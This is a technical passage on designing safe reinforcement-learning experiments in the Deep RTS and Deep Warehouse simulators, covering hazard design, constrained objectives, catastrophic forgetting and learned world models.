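Lava-Maze, one of the dissertation's test environments, adds a hazard to Deep RTS. The map measures 30 by 30 cells, with gold in the middle. If a unit steps into lava, the game ends and the agent receives a negative reward.

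The engine's design makes such changes fairly simple. Each unit is always in one of a few states, such as idle, walking, harvesting or fighting, and researchers can rewrite the rules for switching between them. A lava hazard requires a new tile type and a check each time a unit enters a tile. If the tile is lava, the program ends the game, applies the penalty and records the event. The agent's observation also needs a layer that marks visible lava. Without it, the agent could only memorize the dangerous coordinates.

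Deep RTS connects to agents through the widely used OpenAI Gym interface. The agent sends an action and gets back an observation, a reward, a signal that shows whether the game has ended, and a slot for extra information. That slot is a good place to report lava deaths, so that the researcher can count them without inferring them from the reward. The group's CaiRL toolkit keeps the same interface but does its computing in C++ for speed. Because the interface is shared, a researcher can move an agent from a game to the warehouse simulator with few code changes.

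The width of the safe path largely determines how dangerous such a maze is. Suppose the path to the gold is 15 cells long and one cell wide, with lava on both sides, and the agent already knows the way but still takes a random step one time in twenty. Two of the four possible directions lead into lava, so each step carries a 2.5 per cent risk, and about 32 per cent of trips end in lava. If the path is three cells wide and the agent keeps to the middle, it dies only if it takes two random steps in a row towards the same side, and the risk per trip falls to about 0.5 per cent. A designer who compares two exploration methods on only one of these mazes could easily get a misleading result.

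Lava also does not move, so its nearest equivalent in a warehouse is the edge of the grid, while the main danger comes from other robots, which do move. An agent can also memorise a fixed maze, just as it can memorise the original StarCraft battles, so each game needs a new maze.

In Lava-Maze, a hand-written rule that forbids stepping onto a visible lava tile would prevent every death. The game becomes a harder test when the agent cannot see all the lava or when its orders take effect late.

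### Settings that change the difficulty

Deep RTS measures time in ticks. By default, a unit takes 10 ticks to move one tile or attack once, and a building takes 300 ticks to finish. Lower values make the game behave more like microRTS, while the defaults make it behave more like StarCraft II.

Unit speed affects how much weight the agent gives to distant danger. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tick and units that take ten ticks to cross a tile, lava 15 tiles away is 150 ticks away, and its penalty counts for about 22 per cent of its full value. At one tick per tile, it counts for 86 per cent. If a researcher speeds up the units and the agent becomes more careful, the cause may be the discounting rather than the faster game. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 in the slower version makes the two versions comparable.

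Another switch controls whether actions take time. In the simple mode, an order takes effect within a few frames, so the agent can easily connect an action with its result. In the *durative* mode, an action takes longer to complete, and the agent has to plan around the delay. Warehouse robots also act with a delay, because commands cross a radio network and a heavy robot needs time to respond.

In StarCraft II, terrain that a player has explored stays on the map under fog of war. The 2018 Deep RTS paper listed this form of fog as future work. If the map doesn't keep explored terrain, an agent has to remember where it saw lava.

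These settings can combine to make a task impossible. If a unit sees two tiles ahead but travels three more before it obeys an order to turn, no policy can reliably avoid lava it has not seen before, so the agent's only safe choice is to stand still. Before training, the designer should write a cautious controller by hand and check that it can reach the gold. If it can't, the maze may have no safe solution.

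Deep RTS also has convenience settings, which a hazard study should mostly turn off. One makes workers harvest without further orders, and another makes units fight back when attacked. Both take away decisions the agent should be making.

### Inside Deep Warehouse

In Deep Warehouse, the hazard is traffic. The simulator shows the top of a storage cube as a flat grid on which robots, called taxis, drive. Each cell stands for a stack of containers. Some cells are pickup points, and others are delivery points, which can be active or passive.

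Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2020), in *Towards safe reinforcement-learning in industrial grid-warehousing*, call the simulator ASRS-Lab and describe one episode from order to delivery:

1. The taxi starts at an arbitrary position and receives an order from the scheduling system, which names the location of the goods.
2. It drives there as quickly as it can without hitting another taxi or the edge of the grid.
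3. On arrival it receives a reward, and the scheduler gives it a delivery task with a new destination.
4. It drives to that destination and receives a large reward.

The taxi only drives in this sequence. It doesn't have to dig out a bin from under others, which is one of the main complications in a real storage cube. The episode is therefore hard mainly because of the other taxis, and the dissertation's enormous count of possible stack heights has little to do with it.

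The agent can drive with discrete or continuous controls. The discrete controls raise or lower the thrust and choose a direction. The continuous controls set each of these as a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), which gives the agent far more possibilities to learn. In another mode, the simulation keeps running while the agent chooses its action, which puts a slow agent at a disadvantage.

Thrust makes the task more realistic because a moving taxi cannot stop immediately. Suppose each action can change the speed by one cell per tick. A taxi travelling at four cells per tick then covers six more cells while braking (three, two, then one), so it has to start slowing down well before it reaches the taxi in front.

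The 2019 and 2020 papers allow diagonal moves, but the dissertation excludes them. The dissertation's version models a real grid better, because the rails run in only two directions. Diagonal moves would also give the agent escape routes that a real robot would not have.

In 2019, Andersen and colleagues measured the simulator's speed by counting how many operations a taxi completes per second. They found that the simulator, running on one processor core, was about 1,000 times faster than a real system. It produced a million samples per second when spread over a computing cluster.

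How crowded the grid is matters at least as much as its size. The 2019 experiment put 20 taxis on a 30-by-30 grid. If the taxis are spread evenly, a given cell next to a taxi holds another taxi about 2 per cent of the time. With the same 20 taxis on an 11-by-11 grid, the figure would be about 16 per cent. A result from a large, nearly empty grid is therefore weak evidence about a busy one, and anyone reporting collisions should give the number of taxis along with the size of the grid.

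### Who drives the other taxis

When only one taxi is learning, another controller has to drive the rest. Real installations use hand-written heuristics, which Andersen and colleagues describe as if-else rules combined with ordinary path-finding. Researchers can plug a controller of this kind into Deep Warehouse, along with their own scheduler and scoring.

A basic heuristic needs only two rules. Each taxi drives along the row and then along the column to its target, and it waits whenever the next cell is occupied. A usable version needs a third rule for when two taxis meet head-on, for example that the one with the lower number backs away.

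The learning agent adapts to the heuristic that controls the other taxis. If they always give way, the agent can learn to drive straight at them because they will stop. It then records few collisions and many deliveries. But if the same policy controls all 20 taxis, none of them gives way. The 2019 experiment ran one policy in every taxi, which at least exposes this problem. A warehouse that introduces a learned controller gradually would have some vehicles running the old controller and some running the new one, so the engineer should test several mixtures.

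### How it differs from AutoStore's simulator

AutoStore, a Norwegian company that sells cube-shaped storage systems, has a proprietary simulator, so outside groups cannot freely inspect its code, rebuild it around a learning agent or publish it alongside an experiment. Deep Warehouse is open source, so other researchers can repeat a result or look for mistakes in the rules.

Deep Warehouse is also less specific. It can represent warehouses with aisles or shuttles as well as storage cubes, and it imitates the outward behaviour of commercial systems. Andersen and colleagues call its performance in simulating them "tolerable". The manufacturer's simulator is the natural choice for an engineer who wants to know how many orders a particular AutoStore site will handle. Deep Warehouse suits someone who wants to compare learning methods and change the hazards freely.

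An engineer with access to both simulators could run the same orders, grid and number of robots through each and compare delivery times, waiting times and near misses. Matching delivery times alone would not be enough, because robots can deliver the same number of bins an hour in both simulators while passing a metre apart in one and only centimetres apart in the other.

### Design errors to avoid

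The most common mistake is a reward that does not represent the goal. Andersen and colleagues encountered this problem in their 2020 experiments. Their method did well in a gold-collecting version of Deep RTS but failed to learn a good policy in the full game. They then found that the full game's reward function did not match its objective.

In Gym-microRTS, for example, Huang and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for winning, 4 for each combat unit it produced and 1 for each resource it harvested or valid attack it ordered, so three combat units were worth more than a win. The discount factor of 0.99 per step made the imbalance worse, because a win 1,000 steps away was worth only about 0.0004 points at the start. Training runs that differed only in their random seed earned similar points but could have drastically different win rates.

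In a warehouse, too, a taxi that earns a point for every pickup and can put a bin back where it found it may lift and replace the same bin repeatedly. Deep Warehouse avoids this as long as the scheduler assigns no new pickup until the taxi has delivered its current bin. The simplest way to check any reward is to score a few behaviours by hand before training, including a lazy one and a reckless one, and see whether the desired behaviour scores highest.

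Collision detection is also easy to get wrong. Suppose taxi A is in cell 1 and taxi B is in cell 2, and they drive through each other, swapping places in a single tick. Each cell still holds one taxi afterwards, so a program that only looks for two taxis in one cell misses the collision. The agent will learn to use this gap as a short cut. The program needs to compare the taxis' paths during the tick as well as their final positions, and at higher speeds it has to check every cell they cross.

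A designer can also remove the hazard without noticing. Gym-microRTS hides impossible actions from the agent, such as harvesting from an empty cell, and Huang and colleagues found this essential for learning the full game. But if the same filter also hides moves into lava or into an occupied cell, the agent cannot make the mistake the experiment is supposed to study. Such a filter may well belong in the finished controller, in which case the researcher should report results with and without it.

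Training against too little variety is harder to spot, because the scores look good. When Huang and colleagues trained agents only against CoacAI, the 2020 competition winner, the agents often lost to much simpler programs. Adding three other opponents helped, but even their best agent struggled against Droplet. Droplet usually attacks early and destroys the agent's first barracks, which the other opponents rarely did. The agent kept trying to build another barracks until it ran out of resources. A taxi that has never encountered a blocked pickup point in training might likewise keep driving back to it while a queue forms behind. To look for this problem, the designer can block a few points at random during training and reserve one type of breakdown and one traffic heuristic for the final test.

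## Stating what counts as a catastrophe

Once the game contains a hazard, the designer has to turn an instruction such as "never hit another robot" into a form a learning algorithm can use. The designer can penalize collisions in the reward, limit how often they happen, or change the measure of what makes a policy good. The same robot may take different routes depending on which option the designer chooses.

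### Listing the events

The designer first has to separate catastrophes from ordinary mistakes. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, call an action catastrophic if a human overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. An agent learning to drive may go slowly but may not hit a pedestrian. By the same test, a collision between two warehouse robots is a catastrophe, while putting a bin in the wrong stack is an ordinary mistake.

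*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists other definitions. In one, people label states as safe or unsafe. In another, an agent is safe if it can get from any state it visits to any other, so that it can undo whatever it does. The second definition saves the designer from writing a list of catastrophes, but a jam that staff clear in five minutes would count as one because the robots cannot clear it themselves.

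Once a crash happens, it is often too late to act. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) therefore also defines *danger states*, from which a catastrophe is only a few steps away. A taxi in Deep Warehouse that needs six cells to stop is in a danger state as soon as it has fewer than six free cells ahead.

In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) suggest that designers ask which situations the agent must always avoid, which it should avoid if possible, and whether avoiding them matters more than finishing the task. They also classified 178 risks in 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2022. In 112 cases the action was certain to cause the bad outcome. They identified no risks with a probability below 1 per cent, although they could not assign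 a frequency to 35 of them. On a grid with a thousand trips a day, a 1 per cent chance of a collision per trip would mean ten collisions a day, so the risks an operator could accept are mostly rarer than the ones these papers studied.

### Two routes to the port

Suppose a robot can reach the port by two routes. The fast one earns a reward of 10 and ends in a collision on 2 per cent of trips. The slow one earns 8 and ends in a collision on 0.1 per cent. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the robot earns the same reward even if it collides, minus any penalty.

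The table lists the main ways to tell the agent that collisions matter. G is the return from a trip before any penalty, C the number of collisions, E an average over all possible outcomes, and P a probability. The designer chooses the penalty p, the limits d and δ, and the weight β. ω is a measure of risk, such as how widely returns vary.

| Objective | Formula | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Maximise E[G − pC] | After training; during it, the agent has to collide to learn the penalty |
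| Limit on expected cost | Maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d | After training; during it only if the algorithm restricts every update |
| Limit on probability | Maximise E[G] subject to P(C > 0) ≤ δ | After training; during it only if the algorithm restricts every update |
| Certainty | Maximise E[G] subject to P(C = 0) = 1 | Both, in the strictest versions |
| Worst case | Maximise the minimum of G − pC | After training |
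| Risk term | Maximise E[G − pC] − βω | After training; during it too if ω guides exploration |

Among the 72 papers, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found constraints to be the most common approach, with 18 papers. None used a worst-case objective.

### A price for each collision

With a collision penalty of p, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.02p on average and the slow route 8 − 0.001p. These are equal when p = 2/0.019, or about 105. The agent always takes the fast route when p is below that figure and the slow route when p is above it. If a designer sets p at 100, ten times the reward for a fast delivery, the trained agent will still collide on one trip in fifty.

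In two of their games, Saunders and colleagues made the penalty larger than the highest total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so that no agent could profit by causing a catastrophe on purpose. A penalty of 11 would satisfy that rule for the two routes. It would deter an agent from crashing deliberately but not from taking a 2 per cent risk of a crash. To deter that as well, the penalty must exceed the extra reward from the riskier route divided by the extra probability of a crash.

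This threshold changes with the equipment. If better brakes cut the fast route's collision rate to 0.2 per cent, the threshold rises to 2,000, and an agent with a penalty of 200 switches from the slow route to the fast one. That is the right decision if a collision is really as bad for the operator as losing 200 units of reward, because collisions on the fast route now reduce reward by an average of only 0.4 units per trip. A penalty suits damage that the operator can put a price on. It is harder to defend where a collision could injure someone, or where the operator has promised to keep collisions below a certain rate.

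### A limit on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) keeps collisions out of the reward by adding one or more cost signals, each with its own limit, to an ordinary Markov decision process. In its standard form, the agent maximises its discounted return subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d, where c(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost of the action taken at tick t and d is the limit. Collisions and minor jams can have separate limits, so the designer need not decide how many jams are as bad as one collision.

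Suppose collisions are allowed on at most 0.5 per cent of trips, with no discounting. If the agent takes the fast route a fraction q of the time, its collision rate is 0.02q + 0.001(1 − q), which reaches 0.005 when q is about 0.21. The best permitted policy therefore randomly takes the fast route on about 21 per cent of trips and the slow route on the rest, for an average reward of about 8.4.

A fixed penalty cannot reliably produce this policy. If the penalty is below a threshold, the agent always goes fast. If it is above the threshold, the agent always goes slow, and exactly at the threshold every mixture is equally good. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which no fixed penalty works. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The solution lies inside the interval, but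 minimising cos x plus any fixed multiple of sin x always gives one of the endpoints.

The usual algorithm for a CMDP uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, a penalty that it adjusts during training. The agent maximises E[G] − λ(E[C] − d). After each batch of trips, the algorithm replaces λ with λ + η(C̄ − d), or with zero if that is negative. Here C̄ is the batch's collision rate and η is a step size.

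λ starts at 0, with η = 100 and batches of a thousand trips. The agent takes the fast route and its collision rate exceeds the limit by 0.015, so λ rises by 1.5 per batch. After 71 batches, λ passes the threshold of 105.3 and the agent switches to the slow route. The collision rate is now 0.004 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.4 per batch until the fast route is preferable again. From then on, the agent alternates between the routes, using the fast one in about 21 per cent of batches.

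The long-run average collision rate meets the limit, but if training stops during a fast batch, the finished agent collides four times as often as the limit allows. A neural network changes its policy more gradually, but it can oscillate in the same way. Ramirez and colleagues recommend damping the multiplier's updates when that happens. They also note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no policy can meet the limit. A limit of 0.05 per cent would make the multiplier keep growing here, because even the slow route has a collision rate of 0.1 per cent.

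The limit does not hold during training either. The first 71 batches contain about 1,420 collisions, while the limit allows 355. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), another common method, applies the limit to every policy update, but it also has to estimate the collision rate from sampled trips.

### Penalties and limits in practice

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. In one test, they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried the same 20 values first as penalties and then as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the penalties met the requirement, but 15 of the step sizes did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty. They also argue that limits improve accountability, because lowering a penalty can pass for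 routine tuning, while anyone can see that a limit has been raised from 0.5 to 1 per cent.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports robot simulations in which penalties did better than this argument suggests. A two-legged running robot had to obey a speed limit while the researchers repeatedly removed and restored one of its legs. During training, the average cost per task was 7,368 for ordinary PPO, 496 for CPO, and 577 and 831 for two multiplier methods. PPO with a fixed penalty of 5 per violation and a technique against forgetting lowered the cost to 393 and earned slightly more reward than the three constrained methods. However, the penalty method's results varied widely between runs, and the constrained methods are not designed to push the cost below its limit.

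An agent can also keep its cost low by doing very little. In a second task, a robot arm had to push a button or close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. The two multiplier methods had lower costs than PPO, but they completed only 12 per cent and 1 per cent of their tasks, while PPO completed 89 per cent. CPO completed 85 per cent, at a higher cost than either multiplier method. An evaluation that counts collisions therefore also needs to count deliveries.

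### What an average allows

On a grid with a thousand trips a day, the limit of 0.5 per cent allows an average of five collisions a day. The mixed policy makes about 211 fast trips, with 4.2 collisions on average, and 789 slow ones, with 0.8. The chance of a day without any collision is under 1 per cent. No single collision violates the limit, because the limit applies only to the average. The limit also allows all five collisions to happen at the one junction where technicians work.

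Small differences in how the designer averages collisions change how many the limit allows. If the designer discounts collisions, like rewards, by 0.99 per tick, a nominal limit of 0.5 per cent allows about 1.4 per cent of trips to have a collision 100 ticks in. Gu and colleagues also list a version that averages collisions over ticks. If a trip lasts 100 ticks and a collision counts for one of them, a limit of 0.5 per cent of ticks allows a collision on half of all trips.

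A cost signal summed over an episode can give an agent much less reason to be careful towards the end. In the coffee-mug task, the cost at each of 500 steps is the mug's tilt in degrees. If the arm knocks the mug over at the start and leaves it on its side, the total cost is about 45,000, compared with 90 if the mug falls at the last step.

### Limits that have to hold every time

For some quantities, an average is the wrong thing to limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. If half of its journeys need 60 per cent of a full battery and the other half need 120 per cent, the average is 90 per cent, which is within the battery's capacity, but the car runs out of charge on half its journeys.

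*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter form, in which the total cost must stay within its limit with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires this during training as well. A limit of zero collisions with probability 1 rules out both routes, so the robot has to stay where it is.

A limit on probability is less extreme, but the designer must specify the period it covers. For a single trip with at most one collision, it is the same as the limit on the average. Over a day of a thousand trips, even the slow route has a 63 per cent chance of at least one collision. To bring the daily chance down to 0.5 per cent, the robot would need a route with one collision in about 200,000 trips.

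Most algorithms handle averages more easily than probabilities, so researchers look for a limit on an average that guarantees the probability they want. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a trip of T + 1 ticks and assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe tick and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one. The total cost of a trip is then the number of unsafe ticks minus δ. If the average total cost is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe ticks is at most δ, and therefore so is the probability of at least one.

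The reverse does not hold. A robot that gets wedged against another for ten ticks on 0.2 per cent of trips meets a probability limit of 0.5 per cent, but its expected number of unsafe ticks per trip is 0.02, four times the converted limit of 0.005. The conversion is therefore stricter than necessary. An average can also be too lenient. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) sets a minimum for the average share of time spent in safe states and notes that meeting it is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

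### Worst cases and risk terms

A worst-case objective ignores probabilities. Lipton and colleagues cite a 1994 proposal by Heger for a form of Q-learning based on the minimum return instead of the expected return. With a penalty of 200, the worst fast trip returns −190 and the worst slow trip −192, so this agent takes the fast route, even though it is more dangerous. If it can also wait and get a return of 0, it never leaves. The objective is useful only if some option gets the work done and has a tolerable worst outcome.

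A risk term is a compromise between the average and the worst case. Suppose the penalty is 50, which is too low to stop a risk-neutral agent from taking the fast route. Let ω be the standard deviation of the return, a measure of its typical distance from the average. The fast route has an average of 9 and a standard deviation of 7.0, and the slow route has 7.95 and 1.6. With β = 0.5, the fast route scores 9 − 0.5 × 7.0 = 5.5 and the slow one scores 7.95 − 0.5 × 1.6, or about 7.2. The agent therefore takes the slow route, as it would for any β above about 0.19.

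Standard deviation also counts good surprises as risk, so an agent may avoid a route on which it sometimes delivers unusually early. *Conditional value at risk* avoids this by averaging only the worst outcomes, for example the worst 1 per cent. On the fast route those are all collisions, with a return of −40, while on the slow route only a tenth of them are collisions and the average is 3. Both measures depend on collisions lowering the return. With a penalty of zero, every fast trip in the example returns 10, and neither measure shows any risk. The Agder group's S-DVAE and S-ORACLE also use risk terms.

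### When the network forgets

All these objectives assume that an agent will retain what it has learned about how bad a collision is. A table of Q-learning estimates retains this knowledge, because an estimate changes only when the agent tries that action again. A neural network computes all its estimates with the same weights, so training on one situation can change the estimate for another. Losing earlier learning this way is called *catastrophic forgetting*, whether or not it leads to a crash.

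The problem gets worse as the agent learns to avoid collisions. DQN, the deep form of Q-learning, trains on random samples from a *replay buffer*, a store of recent experience. Suppose the buffer holds a million ticks and each trip lasts 100. While the agent takes the fast route, the buffer contains about 200 collisions. Once the agent has taken the slow route long enough to refill the buffer, it contains about ten, or one tick in 100,000. If the agent stops colliding altogether, the last collision leaves the buffer within 10,000 trips. After that, the size of the penalty makes no difference because no penalty appears in the training data.

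Lipton and colleagues described this mechanism in 2016, in the first version of their paper, and built a small game called Adventure Seeker to demonstrate it. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 per turn, plus some random noise. The reward each turn equals the position, so it is higher further to the right, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. Moving left above a certain point and right below it solves the game. The DQN agent quickly learned a good policy, but as training continued it drifted into always moving right and fell off again.

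Their remedy was a second network, the *fear model*, which predicts whether a catastrophe is near. It trains on equal numbers of danger states and safe states and keeps its examples of danger permanently. Its prediction, multiplied by a fixed factor, lowers the DQN's estimate for any move into a danger state. In Adventure Seeker, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a warning five steps ahead sometimes came too late, so the researchers extended it to 20. In the Atari game Seaquest, the method raised the score but left the rate of catastrophes about the same.

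Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often than other experience, but this did no better than the ordinary DQN. It should have helped if missing data were the whole problem. The network may also have had trouble representing a value that rises steadily towards the edge and then drops abruptly. The game as they describe it has no explicit penalty for falling, only the loss of later rewards, so it does not directly test a large penalty.

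In Pong, Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophe as entering an area near the bottom of the screen. A human blocked every attempt by the agent to enter it for the first 4.5 hours of training. In one version of the experiment, the agent then continued training without blocking but received a penalty larger than its highest possible return whenever it entered. It learned to avoid the area most of the time, but its rate of entry during training levelled off above zero.

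To find out why, they examined an agent that still had its attempts blocked, using the algorithm A3C. They counted its attempts per game with learning on or off, and with actions either drawn at random from the policy's probabilities or fixed to the most probable one:

| Choice of action | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable | 0.079 | 0 |

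Random choices were not the main cause of the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions, because removing them while learning was on raised the rate of attempts. Switching off learning cut the rate by three quarters, or to zero when the agent also stopped choosing at random. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

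An engineer can reduce the danger by freezing the network before using it. But the frozen copy keeps the probabilities the network had when it was frozen, so the engineer should test that copy, not an earlier one. A frozen network also can't adapt when the robots' brakes wear.

### Forgetting in newer methods

Both experiments are about a decade old and used early deep learning methods. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that forgetting persists in three newer methods. They trained a simulated car to park in spaces at four angles, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which discards its experience after each update, lost most of its skill at the first angle soon after training moved to the second. So did Drama, which trains a PPO agent inside a learned dynamics model. A learned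 model therefore does not in itself prevent forgetting. This is relevant to the Agder methods, which also train agents inside a learned model.

The third method, SAC, has a replay buffer of a million steps and retained the first skill for longer. Its performance began to fall around step 1.25 million, when about a quarter of the buffer still came from the first task. Collisions would make up a far smaller share of a warehouse agent's buffer. When all four angles were mixed from the start, each method did about as well as when it trained on each angle separately, but a designer can mix conditions this way only if they know the later ones in advance.

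Techniques to prevent forgetting help only partly and can preserve the wrong behaviour. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) discourages changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. Nolle and colleagues added it to PPO and improved their measure of forgetting from −0.90 to −0.76 at best, where zero means no loss. In the speed-limit experiments by Coursey and colleagues, PPO with EWC broke the limit almost as much as plain PPO on the two-legged robot and more on a four-legged one. EWC had no safe behaviour to preserve, because PPO had learned to run fast and ignore the limit.

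Adding the penalty of 5 per violation gave EWC a safer policy to preserve and reduced the cost to 393 and 312 on the two robots. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), which introduced this combination, had already found that the method forgot less than CPO and met the safety limits about as well. In the coffee-mug task, however, the method completed only 14 per cent of its tasks.

All these studies change the task or the robot's body, whereas the hazard in Pong stayed the same. They show that newer agents still forget, but they do not measure how often an agent forgets a rare danger in an unchanged warehouse. An engineer can check this by saving a few hundred states in which one action would cause a collision and, after every update, recording the probability that the agent takes that action. The engineer would then see the probability jump to 0.3 even if no robot had crashed.

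## Learning a model from the existing controller

Even with a well-chosen objective, an agent has to find out which actions lead to collisions. The Agder group lets it find this out inside a dynamics model learned from recordings of the existing controller, so it doesn't need to control a real robot during training.

### The four steps

1. Record the existing controller at work. Each entry holds the state, the controller's action, the next state and the reward.
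2. Fit a dynamics model to the recordings until its predictions come close enough to what actually happened.
3. Train the new agent inside the model. The agent picks an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the agent learns from the prediction as if it were real.
4. Let the trained agent act on the real system in place of the existing controller.

Andersen and colleagues (2019) turn these steps into an algorithm. The program collects a batch of samples while a predefined policy, such as the existing controller, runs the system. It adjusts the model to reduce the mean squared error between predicted and actual states. Next it picks a recorded state at random, lets the agent act from there for k steps inside the model, and updates the agent's policy. After a set number of these updates, it collects another batch.

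This removes most of the real trial and error, because the agent's practice collisions all happen inside the model. During the first three steps, the warehouse has only the collisions it would have had anyway. Andersen and colleagues say this separation "guarantees safety during training". That is true, but the agent first acts in the real warehouse in step 4, and any flaw in the model that it has learned to rely on will show up then.

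The procedure assumes that the plant doesn't change between recording and handover, and that the log includes everything the controller reacts to. Suppose the controller slows a robot down whenever its motor overheats, and the log omits the temperature. Slow robots then break down more often than fast ones in the recordings. The model may predict that slowing a robot down causes breakdowns, and the agent may learn to keep robots moving fast.

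### What a careful controller never does

The most demanding assumption is that the recordings cover the dangerous states. If the controller always brakes two cells behind another robot, the log contains no example of a robot that kept driving. Every forward move in the log was into an empty cell and ended safely. A network fitted to these examples may predict that driving into an occupied cell is just as safe, and the agent will then choose shorter routes that pass through other robots.

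More recordings of the same kind don't help much. The 2019 algorithm collects every new batch under the predefined policy, so later batches show the same careful driving as the first. Andersen and colleagues warn that a predictive model may collapse entirely in parts of the state space it has not observed.

The model may learn little about collisions even if the log contains some. If 10 million recorded ticks contain 20 collisions, a model that never predicts a collision is still correct on 99.9998 per cent of ticks.

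Training the agent makes the problem worse, because the agent looks for whatever the model rates highest. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned dynamics models, now also called world models, points out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. This happens even when the model's errors are random. If 100 routes are all worth 8 and the model's estimates are typically off by 1 in either direction, the best-looking route will appear to be worth about 10.5. The agent chooses it and gets 8, or far less if the model was wrong about a collision.

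The most direct remedy is to choose or stage recordings that show failures. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) worked with small grid worlds, one of which contains lava. They collected ten recordings per task by hand, chosen to cover the task's informative parts. An engineer who picks recordings this way would want some in which the agent walks into the lava.

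*SAFER* (2026) describes how to stage failures for self-driving cars in a simulator. Partly trained agents and scripted disturbances cause the failures, which run until their consequences are clear. An expert records what the car should have done in each state. A warehouse engineer could stage collisions in Deep Warehouse the same way, but a model trained on them would inherit any mistakes in the simulator's physics.

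The designer's choice of recordings also matters. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained on recorded Minecraft play. Half of the training data consisted of sequences in which the player completed a task, and the other half was an unselected sample. The agent learned to imitate players from the first half only, while the dynamics model learned from the second. Hafner and colleagues did this to avoid "optimistic generations", since a model trained only on successes tends to predict success.

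There is some evidence that a model can predict failures it has not been shown. Prophet, a model of robot arms described in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations but still predicted realistic failures, in which the arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it. But Prophet had been pretrained, unlike a model fitted from scratch to one warehouse's log. Stopping short is also much closer to a successful grasp than a collision is to a normal delivery.

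Some consequences can be coded by hand instead of learned from data. For example, a few lines of code can check whether two predicted paths cross and report a collision, so the model only has to predict where each robot goes. This rule would catch the robot that drives through its neighbour, but it would not help with a jammed bin or a robot that tips over.

Another safeguard is an *ensemble*, a set of models fitted separately to the same recordings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using ensembles to estimate uncertainty. Where the models' predictions differ, the agent is probably in a situation the recordings cover poorly and should be careful. However, if every recorded move forward was safe, the models may all predict that moving forward is always safe.

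### DVAE: from one state to the next

The Dreaming Variational Autoencoder (DVAE) builds on the *autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input, such as a picture of the warehouse grid, into a short list of numbers called a code. The decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. Because the code is so small, the encoder has to keep what matters most for rebuilding the picture.

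An ordinary autoencoder may leave gaps between its codes. Two codes can each stand for a sensible picture while a code halfway between them decodes into nonsense. A *variational* autoencoder closes these gaps by adding noise. For each number in the code, the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. Nearby codes therefore have to decode into similar pictures. Training minimises

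loss = reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Here x is the input and z the code. The *posterior*, q(z | x), is the range of codes the encoder gives for that input. The *prior*, p(z), is a fixed bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior, and β is a weight, normally 1. For each number in the code, KL equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This penalty is zero if the encoder returns the prior itself, and it grows as the code describes its input more precisely, reaching about 3.8 if μ is 2 and σ is 0.1.

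DVAE changes the input and the output. Its encoder takes the present state and an action, and its decoder produces the next state. The reconstruction error is the difference between this prediction and the state that followed in the recording. To predict further ahead, the program feeds the predicted state back in with another action, and it can repeat this for any number of steps.

The first version had severe difficulty with continuous states, such as exact positions and speeds. DVAE-2 has a "view" part that encodes each state, a "reason" part that processes recent codes with a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step), and a "control" part that chooses the action. The memory is necessary because a single picture of the grid doesn't show how fast a robot is moving.

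DVAE-2 can also choose between several encoders. It keeps a running total of each one's prediction error and uses the one with the lowest total. It would reject an encoder that does much better just before a collision but slightly worse overall, because such moments are rare in the recordings.

### When the code goes blank

A more precise code adds more to the training loss, so the network may reach a lower loss by leaving something out. Take an 11-by-11 grid in which the cell containing a taxi has the value 1 and the other 120 cells have the value 0. With β = 1, a code that identifies the taxi's cell adds at least ln 121, or about 4.8, to the loss. Without this information, the prediction with the lowest error is 1/121 in every cell, which gives a total squared error of about 0.99. Leaving the taxi out therefore gives a much lower loss, and the network predicts a uniformly faint grey grid.

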